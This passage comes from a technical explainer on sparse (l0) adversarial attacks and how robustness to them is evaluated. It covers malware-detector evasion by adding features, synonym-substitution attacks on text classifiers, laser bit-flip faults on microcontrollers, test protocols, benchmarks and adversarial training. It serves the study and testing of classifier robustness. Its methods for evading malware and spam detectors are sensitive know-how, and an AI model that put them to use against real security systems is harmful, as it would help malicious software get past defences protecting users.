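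This holds however many features the attacker adds, so the budget no longer matters. But a monotone detector can't count any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%, and report that their design largely avoids this loss. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise features.

### Does a changed vector match a real program?

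A detector converts an app into a feature vector, but there is no general way to convert a vector back into an app. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) therefore object that a vector which fools the detector may match no working program. Even when a matching program exists, building it can add features the attacker didn't plan, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If 20 planned features bring in 15 others, the l0 count is 35, and the extra features may raise or lower the detector's score.

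Pierazzi and colleagues also criticise the attack by Grosse and colleagues. Declaring an unused permission leaves the program working, but a filter could remove the declaration before the app reaches the detector. They also consider a limit on the number of changed features less relevant to real programs, because an altered app can still work and avoid suspicion after far more than 20 changes.

The main reply is a theorem from the same paper, which shows that a real attack can exist only if an attack on the feature vector exists under the same domain rules. Proving that no permitted vector fools the detector would therefore rule out real attacks as well. Herzog and colleagues similarly call attacks on vectors a "theoretical upper-bound".

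Even with the theorem, an l0 test that rules out every attack changing up to 20 features doesn't rule out an attack using a real program that differs in 35. The rules must also permit every change a real attacker could make. This gap between vectors and real objects hardly exists for digital images, because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

Nor does the gap protect detectors in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded DREBIN's original detector and a hardened version with working apps.

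It is less clear whether defences built on feature vectors stop real attacks. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) reports that such defences can fail, but succeed once the attacker model accounts for conserved features, which malware must keep to function. In the 2025 competition, the winning detector beat the next best by up to 266% when the attacker changed feature vectors and by up to 217% when the attacker changed the apps themselves. This suggests that some robustness carries over to real attacks, although these are relative margins reported by the winners, and the attacker in the second test knew neither the detector nor its features.

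In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that training a Windows malware detector on unrealistic examples from PGD did little or nothing to improve its resistance to realistic attacks, even with more examples. The unrealistic examples were much faster to produce, taking 0.002 seconds each compared with 45 seconds for a realistic one. PGD usually changes many features, so this result is weaker evidence about training on feature vectors with few changes.

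### Replaced words

In text, a budget of k replaced words is an l0 budget in which each word is a component. Every replacement also has to preserve the meaning. Take a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and this sentence:

> The plot is thin but the acting is superb.

Suppose the tester allows these replacements:

| Word | Replacements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| plot | story, storyline, narrative | 3 |
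| thin | weak, flimsy, slight | 3 |
| but | yet | 1 |
| acting | performance | 1 |
| superb | excellent, brilliant, wonderful, outstanding | 4 |

With k = 1 there are 12 possible attacks. Multiplying the list lengths for each pair of words and adding the products gives 54 attacks that replace exactly two words, so k = 2 allows 66 attacks in total. Another 112 attacks replace three words, which brings the total for k = 3 to 178.

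The tester can run all 66 two-word attacks and get an exact answer for this list. Without the list, a vocabulary of 30,000 words would give about 32 billion ways to replace two of the nine words. Longer texts need a selective search even with a list. A review with 100 replaceable words and five options for each has about 2.4 x 10¹¹ attacks with at most five replacements.

Limiting the number of changed words does not preserve a sentence's meaning. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" changes only one word, but it also changes the correct label, so a classifier that switches to "negative" is correct. A thesaurus may also list "scheme" or "patch of land" for "plot", neither of which fits when "plot" means a story. If the list of allowed replacements is too loose, some of the successful attacks will be sentences that mean something different from the original. If it is too strict, the tester will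 miss attacks that a reader would accept. As with images, people should check a sample of the successful attacks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues use TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, as a realistic attack on text. Training on a faster, unrealistic attack gave only limited protection against TextFooler.

The unit of counting matters for text as it does for colour pixels. Some classifiers represent a text by a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, so replacing "superb" with "brilliant" changes two entries, one from 1 to 0 and one from 0 to 1. Inserting a word at the front of a sentence moves every later word one place, and a comparison by position would count them all as changed. A tester who allows insertions should count edits instead.

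Herzog and colleagues recall that Lowd and Meek showed over twenty years ago how adding a few "good words" typical of legitimate email could get a message past a spam filter. Against a filter that records which words occur, this is an add-only attack like the one on malware features.

### Tables with linked fields

A record in a table can mix whole numbers, amounts of money, dates and categories. Some fields also depend on others. Consider three fields that describe a network connection:

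| Field | Original | One field changed | Valid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Packets | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Average bytes per packet | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 |

No real connection could produce the middle record, because 12,000 bytes in 20 packets average 600 bytes each. The smallest valid change in this example affects two of the three fields, even though the attacker chose only one of them. A paper should therefore state whether k counts every field that differs or only those the attacker chose.

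Categorical fields cause a similar problem. A field with five options is often stored as five zeros and ones, only one of which is 1. Switching the option changes two components, and flipping only one leaves the field with no option selected or with two. An attacker with a feature budget of 1 therefore can't change the category. Counting changed fields instead of components avoids this, just as a pixel budget counts a pixel once even if several of its color channels change.

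Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish rules that put a field beyond the attacker's control, rules that require a field to hold a particular type of data, and rules that link fields by a formula. An attack can enforce formulas by changing only the independent fields and recalculating the others after each step, or by penalising records that break a rule. MoEvA2, a general attack for data with such rules, requires the user to write them as formulas, which usually takes a domain expert. The FENCE attack is designed to make realistic changes to network data.

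An incomplete list of rules lets impossible records count as successes and makes the model look weaker than it is. Adding rules that don't exist in practice makes it look stronger. Testers should check every successful record against the full list, since the model usually won't reject an impossible one.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) trained on unrealistic PGD examples effectively resisted the FENCE attack. They attribute this to the two attacks moving botnet records in similar directions, which did not happen with malware.

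### Flipping one bit with a laser

An attacker with physical access to a device may be able to alter data inside its chips. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) asked how this could affect an image classifier on a small device. A colour pixel has 24 bits, eight for each channel. Flipping one bit of a channel gives an l0 count of 1, whether it is the highest bit, which moves the channel's value by 128 of the 255 steps, or the lowest, which moves it by one.

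A software test on CIFAR-10 used existing few-pixel attacks to find sensitive pixels and then tried single-bit faults in them. In a picture of a horse, the ten selected pixels had 240 bits, and 19 of the flips caused an error. In two other pictures, flipping one bit changed the classification of a deer to "cat" and of a truck to "ship". These are examples, and the overview gives no success rate for a whole test set.

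A tester can measure that rate directly, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 24,576 bits to flip. The test with eight extreme colours from the section on one-pixel attacks doesn't cover these changes, since most bit flips produce values between the extremes.

In a separate experiment, Dumont and colleagues opened the back of a 32-bit microcontroller and aimed a laser at its flash memory while the chip was reading a number. The chip was running a short test program, not a classifier. The researchers could repeatably change any chosen bit of the number from 0 to 1 without altering the stored data, but never from 1 to 0. They changed two bits at once by adding a second beam.

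They therefore didn't demonstrate the whole attack, in which a laser alters a pixel and a running network gives the wrong answer. On such chips, flash memory usually holds the network's parameters, while SRAM holds intermediate results. Other researchers have attacked SRAM with lasers.

The attacker needs an opened chip, laser equipment and precise timing, and must also know which bit to hit. Dumont and colleagues found the harmful bits by running the model repeatedly on a known picture. With a live camera, the attacker would have to predict the picture or find a bit that works on many pictures.

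*SoK* (2025), an introduction to fault attacks, reports that lasers can still change single bits or bytes in modern circuits. Attackers can also aim light at the sensor instead of the chip. *Light Commands* (2020) describes earlier work that made a LiDAR, a laser-based distance sensor, register an object that wasn't there. Such an attack doesn't require opening the chip, but it may change many readings at once, which would exceed a small l0 budget.

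### Broken sensors

A camera with ten dead pixels changes at most ten pixels of each image, so a classifier that no 10-pixel attack can fool will also tolerate the dead pixels. But because nobody chose where the dead pixels are, a classifier that fails under attack may still work well with a broken camera.

If the 19 harmful flips were the only ones among the horse picture's 24,576 bits, a random flip would cause an error about once in 1,300 times, whereas an attacker who knew them would succeed every time. Dumont and colleagues examined only ten pixels, so the true share of harmful flips may be higher. They expect a random change to have no effect on a well-trained network's prediction.

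To test how a model handles sensor faults, the tester should choose pixel positions at random instead of searching for the worst ones. The tester should use the same positions for all test images, because a dead pixel doesn't move, and then repeat the test with other positions to see how much the accuracy varies. If possible, the fault should be added before the camera processes the image, because most colour cameras work out each pixel's colour partly from neighbouring sensor cells, so one dead cell can affect several pixels.

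For sensor readings, the tester has to decide what counts as one component. Suppose a machine has 40 sensors and a model looks at the last 60 readings from each. One stuck sensor can change 60 of the 2,400 values, so a budget of one sensor fits better than a budget of one value. If all 40 sensors drift slightly, as they might when the temperature changes, nearly every value differs, and a limit on the size of the changes fits better than a limit on their number.

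## Measuring robustness and checking the result

Testing a model with faults at random positions measures its average performance, but a robustness test has to find the worst case. How close the test gets to the worst case depends on the attack. Croce and colleagues ran three attacks with a budget of 24 pixels on the l2-trained and l1-trained CIFAR-10 networks from the section on rules. The table converts their robust errors into robust accuracy.

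| Attack | l2-trained network | l1-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 40.7% | 35.1% |
| PGD0 | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 14.3% | 19.0% |

A tester who ran only CornerSearch on the l2-trained network would report almost three times its accuracy under Sparse-RS. The tester would also pick the wrong model, because the l2-trained network is more accurate under the two weaker attacks but the l1-trained network is more accurate under the strongest.

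When an attack could change up to 24 channel values instead of 24 pixels, the l1-trained network did better under all five attacks, but its lead varied from 13 to 25 points.

### A protocol

1. State the threat model, including whether k counts pixels or channel values.
2. Choose the test images at random before running any attack. Keep the images that the model gets wrong, and use the same images for every model.
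3. Run a strong gradient attack on them.
4. Run a search attack that doesn't use gradients on the same images.
5. Check every reported success, and count an image as broken if either attack succeeds.
6. Double the step limit and run both attacks again. Stop when doubling it breaks hardly any more images.
7. Repeat the test for several values of k and report the whole curve.

For step 5, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes running the model once more on each attacked image and confirming that the predicted label is wrong, that at most k pixels differ from the original, and that all values lie between 0 and 1.

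Testers may adjust an attack's settings on the test images, because every checked success is a real error no matter how they found it. To show that a new attack is stronger than an old one, however, they should choose the settings on other images, because otherwise the new attack has an unfair advantage. Comparisons between models should also be fair, so testers should tune the attack equally for each model.

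Combining two attacks is worthwhile even when both are strong. On an ImageNet transformer with a budget of 50 pixels, Sparse-AutoAttack left 28.4% of images correctly classified and GRS left 26.4%, but only 23.4% survived both.

The step limit matters because search attacks improve slowly. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still breaking new images after 10,000 iterations. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, an earlier version of GRS left 58.0% of images unbroken after 10,000 steps on a network with sparse adversarial training, and 55.3% after 23,000. When the attack was run twice for 10,000 steps each, 55.8% of images survived both runs. But the two shorter runs beat the long one in nine of 13 CIFAR-10 settings, despite using less computation, so some of the extra steps should go into fresh starts.

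### Why one value of k is not enough

The next table gives robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack for two other CIFAR-10 networks, again from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The 20-pixel row comes from 2,000 images and the other rows from 1,000.

| Pixels | l∞-trained network | l2-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| 15 | 10.8% | 13.2% |
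| 20 | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

At 20 pixels, the l∞-trained network seems slightly better until GRS is used, which leaves it with 4.6% against 6.4% for the l2-trained network. Almost the same share of images survives both attacks on each network (3.8% and 3.9%). A reader who saw only the results for k = 20 would conclude that the networks are equally robust, but at five pixels the l2-trained network is 15 points ahead.

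A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each k, unlike a minimum-change attack, but the tester can reuse successes from smaller budgets. If an attack makes the model misclassify an image with 10 changes, it also succeeds at k = 24, because the larger budget allows the same 10 changes.

### Sparse-AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the usual test under l∞ and l2 limits, runs four different attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), by Zhong and Liu, does the same for pixel budgets with three attacks in this order:

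1. Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient
2. Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient
3. Sparse-RS

Each attack may take up to 10,000 iterations per image. Once an attack succeeds on an image, later attacks skip that image, so the order of the attacks affects the running time but should hardly affect the result. Zhong and Liu chose the order by speed and success rate.

Sparse-AutoAttack leaves out several parts of AutoAttack, including its adaptive step sizes and momentum, because they didn't help under an l0 limit. It also leaves out targeted attacks, because Sparse-PGD found more errors in one long untargeted run than in shorter runs aimed at particular classes with the same total number of gradient computations.

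On the networks from the 20-pixel comparison in the section on gradient attacks, sAA left 6.7% of images correctly classified for the l∞-trained network, 4.9% for the l2-trained one and 16.9% for the l1-trained one. Each figure is one or two points below that of the best single attack. On the network trained on sparse attacks, sAA left 61.7%, almost the same as Sparse-RS alone.

Attacking 1,000 images on that last network took 148 minutes on a V100 graphics card, about as long as running the three attacks separately, because the gradient attacks failed on most images. On weaker models, few images reach the later stages, so the test is faster.

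Using sAA still requires a choice of settings, although Zhong and Liu call it parameter-free. Their evaluation script gives Sparse-RS different settings, including a different loss, for ordinary and adversarially trained models, so testers have to report which ones they used.

Stopping at the first successful attack on each image also hides how well Sparse-RS would do alone, because it never runs on the images that the gradient attacks broke. The tester can measure this by running all three attacks on a few hundred images. Even with early stopping, if Sparse-RS breaks many images that both gradient attacks missed, the tester can see that the model's gradients may be misleading.

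sAA is a good minimum for a pixel budget, but its result is still an upper bound. Adding GRS lowered the robust accuracy further in nearly all of the 18 main settings of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, by up to five points.

### How AttackBench scores attacks

sAA tests models. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, instead compare the attacks themselves. They give every attack the same models and images, and at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and saves the best adversarial example, because many implementations return the last one they tried.

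Their measure, called optimality, compares an attack's curve of robust accuracy with the best curve anyone could assemble from all the attacks in the benchmark. That combined curve uses the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image. Let c be the model's accuracy without an attack and K the smallest budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. The optimality of an attack on one model is

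> (c·K − area under the attack's curve) / (c·K − area under the combined curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to K. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the best known result and 0% if it never finds an error with fewer than K changes. The overall score is the average over all models.

For each image that the model classified correctly, the formula gives the attack a score of K minus the number of changes it needed, or zero if it needed K or more. Optimality is the attack's total score divided by the best possible total. Here are four images with invented results.

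| Image | Fewest changes known | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | no error found |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | no error found |

K is 20, so the best possible total is 18 + 15 + 12 + 0 = 45. Attack A's total is 17 + 15 + 8 + 0 = 40, which is 89% of the best possible total. Attack B's total is 33, or 73%, although it failed on half of the images.

One very robust image can change the scores a lot. If image 4 needed at least 200 changes, K would be 200 and attack A would score 99%, even though it did no better on the first three images. A tester who cares about small budgets should therefore look at the curves as well as the scores.

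### The l0 ranking

Cinà and colleagues compared five gradient-based l0 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They counted an attack as successful regardless of how many components it changed.

| Attack | Optimality, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| FMN | 85.3% | 98.7% | 100% |
| VFGA | 80.2% | 94.4% | 63.6% |
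| PGD0 | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| PDPGD | 39.3% | 99.5% | 100% |

On ImageNet, σ-zero had an optimality of 99.8%, and the top three attacks stayed in the same order. VFGA came third with 71.2%, even though it failed on more than a third of the images. PDPGD succeeded on every image but scored only 53.6% because it changed more components than necessary.

σ-zero's scores mean that it nearly always matched the best of these five attacks, which is a small pool. Sparse-PGD is missing, and so are searches without gradients, such as Sparse-RS. Several of σ-zero's developers also built AttackBench, so the ranking isn't fully independent evidence for their attack.

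PGD0 was also at a disadvantage because it needs k in advance. The benchmark had to run it at several values of k to find the smallest one that worked, all within the same 2,000 passes. Its score doesn't measure how well it does when it can use all the passes on one value.

The benchmark also showed that an attack's results can depend heavily on its implementation. One l1 attack, APGD, scored 90.9% with its developers' code but about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which restarted it five times by default and so used up the passes too early. Foolbox's version of FMN for l0 crashed, and the original code of Brendel and Bethge's attack crashed whenever some images didn't start out misclassified.

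There appears to be no public ranking of models by l0 robustness. RobustBench ranks models, but its stated coverage in November 2025 was l∞ limits, l2 limits and common corruptions. The AttackBench website ranks attacks, not models. Anyone comparing two models' l0 robustness has to rely on separate papers, which often use different budgets and attacks.

### A test with 1,000 images

Suppose a tester wants to measure a CIFAR-10 model's robustness to changes in up to 24 pixels. They draw 1,000 test images at random, and the model classifies 900 of them correctly. They run Sparse-PGD as the gradient attack and Sparse-RS as the search, and double the step limit with each new run. The next table uses invented numbers to show how many images the model still classifies correctly.

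| Steps per attack | After the gradient attack | After the search | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 492 | 521 | 395 |
| 5,000 | 476 | 450 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 470 | 420 | 360 |

The tester decided beforehand to stop once doubling the limit breaks fewer than 10 more images. The last doubling broke eight, so the tester stopped there, with a robust accuracy of 36.0%. The gradient attack alone would have given 47.0% and the search alone 42.0%.

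These counts include only successes that passed the checks. In the last round, the attacks reported success on 543 images. Two of these were classified correctly again after rounding, and one exceeded the limit with 25 changed pixels, which left 540.

The attack success rate is 540 / 900 = 60.0% if the 100 inputs misclassified before the attack are excluded, and 640 / 1,000 = 64.0% if they are included. Reporting the counts avoids confusion between the two rates: 1,000 inputs in total, 900 classified correctly before the attack and 360 classified correctly after it.

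Another random sample of 1,000 images would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which is the typical size of this sampling error, is

> √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,000) = 0.015

or 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide in each direction, from 33% to 39%. With 100 images the standard error would be 4.8 points, and with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 it would be 0.5.

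The sampling error doesn't cover misclassifications that the attacks missed. These always make robust accuracy too high, whereas sampling can move it either way. The fall from 395 to 360 images isn't due to sampling error, since all three rounds used the same images.

Now suppose 390 images survive on a second model, three points more than on the first. Both models were tested on the same images, so only the images on which their results differ matter for the comparison. The difference looks like it could be chance if we use the standard error of 1.5 points on each figure, but those separate errors ignore this pairing.

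- If 60 images survive only on the second model and 30 only on the first, the difference of 30 images has a standard error of about √90 = 9.5 images. Chance is an unlikely explanation.
- If the numbers are 180 and 150, the difference is again 30 but the standard error is √330 = 18 images. The second model may be no better.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares attacks in this way, using McNemar's test. On the ImageNet transformer, with a limit of 50 changed pixels, GRS broke 50 images that sAA missed, and sAA broke 30 that GRS missed. These counts were enough to establish a two-point difference with only 1,000 images.

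Finally, the tester runs the attacks with other budgets. With a budget of 50 pixels, the attacks fail on 131 images, but they had already succeeded on six of those with a budget of 24. The tester therefore reports 125 images as robust, or 12.5%.

### Signs that an attack has failed

An attack that may change every component could replace the whole image with a picture from another class, so it should always succeed. If a minimum-change attack with no limit on the changes succeeds on fewer than 100% of images, something is wrong with the attack or with how the tester ran it. For example, the l0 version of Brendel and Bethge's attack succeeded on only 14.7% of images when it wasn't given a starting point. Foolbox's l1, l2 and l∞ versions had the same problem in tests by Cinà and colleagues, succeeding on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images. For a fixed-budget attack, the tester can run the same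 check by setting k to the total number of pixels.

When a search attack that uses only the model's scores succeeds on more images than a gradient attack, the gradient attack has missed some adversarial examples. In a small ImageNet test by Croce and Hein that allowed changes to at most 100 pixels, the score-based CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of images, while the gradient attacks SparseFool and PGD0 succeeded on 49.4% and 39.3%.

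A gradient attack may find fewer adversarial examples than a black-box attack because it is weak or because the model's gradients are misleading. Measuring robust accuracy at several values of k can help tell which. On one network trained on sparse attacks, raising k from 5 to 30 pixels lowered robust accuracy from 73.0% to 19.5% under Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, but only from 80.4% to 72.0% under Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient. Sparse-PGD is strong against most other models, so the small drop here suggests that this network's gradients are misleading.

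Robust accuracy should never exceed the accuracy without an attack, since the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* reports a network, trained on one-step attacks, that classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly and 90.4% of images altered by a one-step attack. Its robust accuracy under sAA was 0.0%. The network had learned to recognise the one-step attack, so high accuracy against the attack used in training is almost no evidence of robustness.

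Robust accuracy that rises with k is another warning sign. Either the attack searches badly at the larger budget or the tester used different images for different budgets.

### Counting and rounding errors

Mixed units can be hard to spot because papers often write only "k" or "ε" without naming the unit. For the usual budget for training on sparse attacks on CIFAR-10, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives 120 pixels, while *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* gives 360 channel values. If the attacked images are available, the reader can identify the unit by counting the changed pixels and the changed channel values.

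A success rate's value at k = 0 indicates which images it includes. The value should be zero if the paper left out images that the model already got wrong. If it is 10%, the model probably misclassified 10% of the images before the attack, and the paper counted them as successes.

Tiny changes can make the count of changed components too low or too high. Some attacks leave tiny changes in nearly every component, as Cinà and colleagues found for σ-zero without its threshold. If a script ignores all changes below 0.01, an attack that altered 3,000 components may seem to have altered 20. The count can be too high because adding a change and then subtracting it can leave a component a hundred-millionth away from its original value, and a strict comparison counts that component as changed. Setting the small changes to exactly zero, running the model again and counting every remaining difference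 solves both problems.

Saving an image with 8 bits per channel rounds each value to a multiple of 1/255. A value of 0.7 corresponds to 178.5, so the file stores 178 or 179. The error is at most 0.002 per value, or 0.14 in total for the 72 channel values of 24 pixels. This small error can undo an attack that, like σ-zero, stops right at the boundary.

The tester should round the original image to the 256 levels an 8-bit image can store before attacking it. Scaling a photograph to 224 x 224 pixels usually produces values between these levels, so saving the attacked version can slightly alter nearly all of its 150,528 channel values and raise the l0 count from a few dozen to over 100,000. Software that cuts off decimals instead of rounding can have a similar effect, since it turns 152.9999 into 152 instead of 153. The tester should also save attacked images in a lossless format such as PNG,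 because JPEG compression changes pixels all over the image.

### Which models researchers have tested

Most l0 results come from convolutional networks on small images. Zhong and Liu tested residual networks, a common convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. The ordinary traffic-sign network was correct on 99.9% of unaltered images. When the attacker could change 600 of 50,176 pixels, the network's accuracy fell to 0.3% under Sparse-PGD and 18.0% under Sparse-RS. Testing only with Sparse-RS, the search attack, would have overstated the network's robustness.

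Only a few results exist for vision transformers. BruSLeAttack fooled an ordinary transformer less often than a ResNet-50 (see the section on attacks that use only the model's answers). *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* adds results for XCiT, a transformer with l∞ adversarial training. The table shows the share of ImageNet images that survived both sAA and GRS for XCiT and for the most robust of four convolutional networks, three of which also had l∞ training.

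| Pixels | XCiT | Most robust convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42.9% | 16.9% |
| 50 | 23.4% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 2.9% |

The transformer keeps a clear lead at all three budgets, but it still classifies fewer than a quarter of images correctly when the attack can change 50 pixels. The lead may come from differences in training rather than from the transformer's design. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 20 pixels, a small XCiT still classified 7.4% of images correctly, compared with 2.6% to 4.2% for four convolutional networks with l∞ training. A convolutional network with l2 training did better than all of them, at 11.1%.

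The choice of attack also affects the measured robustness of transformers. On the ImageNet XCiT with at most 50 pixels changed, Sparse-RS alone left 40.3% of images correctly classified, nearly twice the share that survived both sAA and GRS.

The comparisons in this section don't include any vision-language models, which process images and text together. The protocol applies directly if such a model chooses between fixed captions, because each caption acts as a class and its match with the image acts as the score. The tester should then report the exact captions, since adding one similar to the correct caption can make errors easier to cause. If the model writes free text, the tester first needs a rule for deciding which answers are wrong. Many such models also vary their wording at random, so the tester should fix the random seed or repeat each question, for both unaltered and attacked images.

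## Training and detection as defences

The networks with the best published results against sparse attacks were trained on such attacks. In adversarial training, an attack changes each batch of training images to make the current network fail, and training then adjusts the network's weights so that it does better on the changed images. The attack runs on every batch, so it has to be fast. Zhong and Liu train with Sparse-PGD, their gradient attack, and limit it to 20 steps.

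### Two ways to train on sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu combine Sparse-PGD with two existing training methods and call the results sAT and sTRADES. Let x be the original image, x′ the attacked one, y the true label and p the list of class probabilities. The losses are

> sAT: CE(p(x′), y)
>
> sTRADES: CE(p(x), y) + β·KL(p(x), p(x′)), usually with β = 6

CE is the cross-entropy, which here equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical.

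Suppose the network gives a blurry photograph of a dog a 60% probability of being a dog and 40% of being a cat, and gives the same probabilities after an attack. The second term of sTRADES is then zero. The sAT loss is still 0.51 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.6), so training keeps pushing the prediction for the attacked image towards 100% dog. sTRADES rewards correct answers on the original image and stable answers under attack, while sAT has no term for the original image.

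Zhong and Liu also adapt the attack to its short run of 20 steps. They pick either the sparse or the unprojected gradient at random for each batch, which takes no longer than using one of them throughout. The attack draws new position scores only after the mask has stayed the same for 10 steps rather than three, because frequent restarts would waste too much of a short run.

They also use a larger k in training than in testing. On CIFAR-10, the attack may change up to 120 pixels in training and 20 in testing. On ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the limits are 1,200 and 200.

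### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). The last three rows use a different network for each budget, so the first column gives a range.

| Training | No attack | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l∞ limit (PORT) | 84.6% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 6.7% |
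| l2 limit (PORT) | 89.8% | 30.6% | 13.8% | 4.9% |
| l1 limit (l1-APGD) | 80.7% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| l0 limit, PGD0 attacks | 77.5–85.8% | 15.1% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| sAT | 80.9–86.4% | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8–90.3% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

Training a network against attacks whose changes are limited in size helps when the attacker can alter 10 pixels, but most of the benefit is gone at 20. Zhong and Liu tested ten networks trained this way, and none kept more than 17% accuracy under 20-pixel attacks. sTRADES does far better and loses only about four percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

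Croce and Hein reported 46.0% robust accuracy at 10 pixels after training on l0 attacks. Zhong and Liu trained new networks with the same settings, and sAA left 15.1% of images correctly classified (the PGD0 row). The networks differ, so this isn't a direct retest, but much of the 46.0% probably reflects weaker attacks in the earlier evaluation.

### Patches that fit within the budget

The results for sAT and sTRADES are also upper bounds, and other experiments by Zhong and Liu imply that these bounds are much too high. Zhong and Liu also used small patches to attack networks trained on scattered changes. These patches cover no more pixels than the original budget allows.

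| Network | Budget | sAA, free positions | sAA, patches only | Pixels in the patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 61.7% | 46.7% | 18 (two of 3 x 3) |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | 200 pixels | 61.2% | 10.0% | 200 (two of 10 x 10) |

Every successful patch attack in the table also counts as a success under the pixel budget, so the true robust accuracy when the changed pixels can be anywhere is at most 46.7% for the first network and 10.0% for the second. This assumes that both tests used the same networks, as the identical accuracies on unaltered images suggest.

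Zhong and Liu see the drop as a sign that robustness doesn't carry over to kinds of changes missing from the training. That may explain why the networks fail, but the higher figures still overstate robustness, because the attacks that were free to choose positions failed to find these patches.

sTRADES still has the highest measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the other networks' figures for free positions might also fall if a tester added patches. On ImageNet-100, where the ordinary network scores 0.0%, the gain from sAT shrinks from 61 points to at most 10. Training on patches of the tested shape gives 72.3% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on ImageNet-100 against those patches. Anyone who tests a network trained on scattered changes should add patch attacks of up to k pixels to the usual suite.

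### Why training with one-step attacks fails

Training sAT on CIFAR-10 took 5 hours and 16 minutes on one RTX 6000 Ada graphics card, and on ImageNet-100 it took 325 hours. Using one attack step per batch instead of 20 would save most of that time. When Zhong, Huang and Liu tried this in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

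Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. It happened to the one-step sAT network in the previous section, which scored 90.4% against its own training attack and 0.0% under sAA.

Under l∞ and l2 limits, researchers have traced the problem to changes of the wrong size. Zhong, Huang and Liu tested whether size was also the cause under l0 limits by attacking that network with one-step changes that were scaled down but kept in the same positions.

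| Share of the full change | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 69.8% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

Smaller changes do slightly more harm, but accuracy never falls below 69%, even though practically every image can be misclassified within the budget. The attack must therefore be choosing the wrong pixels. On networks trained with 20 steps, one-step attacks and sAA changed almost entirely different pixels, which supports this explanation. GradAlign and ATTA, remedies developed for other limits, also left robust accuracy at 0.0%.

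Training with a larger k helps cover the relevant pixel positions, because a set of 120 pixels is more likely to include those that a strong 20-pixel attack would pick. With one-step attacks, however, a larger k also makes training unstable. The one-step sAT network trained at 120 pixels had an accuracy of only 32.5% on unaltered images and 0.0% under sAA.

### The rough loss surface

Zhong, Huang and Liu give a second reason, which concerns how the loss responds to the network's weights. Training relies on the gradient with respect to the weights changing gradually. In adversarial training, however, a small change in the weights can make a different attack the worst one. They prove that, between two nearby settings of the weights,

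> change in the gradient ≤ A·(change in the weights) + B·(distance between the two worst attacks) + 4L

where A, B and L describe how smoothly the network itself responds. As the weights move less, the first term shrinks to zero, but the second need not. It can be very large under an l0 limit, because two allowed attacks can be so far apart (see the section on gradient attacks).

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the gradient jumps, but one measurement gives some support. With one changed pixel, the gradients from a one-step and a 10,000-step attack were 15.8 apart on average, compared with less than 0.001 under l1, l2 and l∞ limits. The networks were trained differently, so part of the gap may reflect larger gradients overall.

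Roughness can also make training with 20 steps fail. Zhong and Liu's version of sAT stops each attack as soon as it causes an error, which keeps the gradients from becoming too large. Without this early stopping, 20-step sAT showed catastrophic overfitting at a training budget of 40 pixels and diverged at 120 pixels.

### Soft labels and Fast-LS-l0

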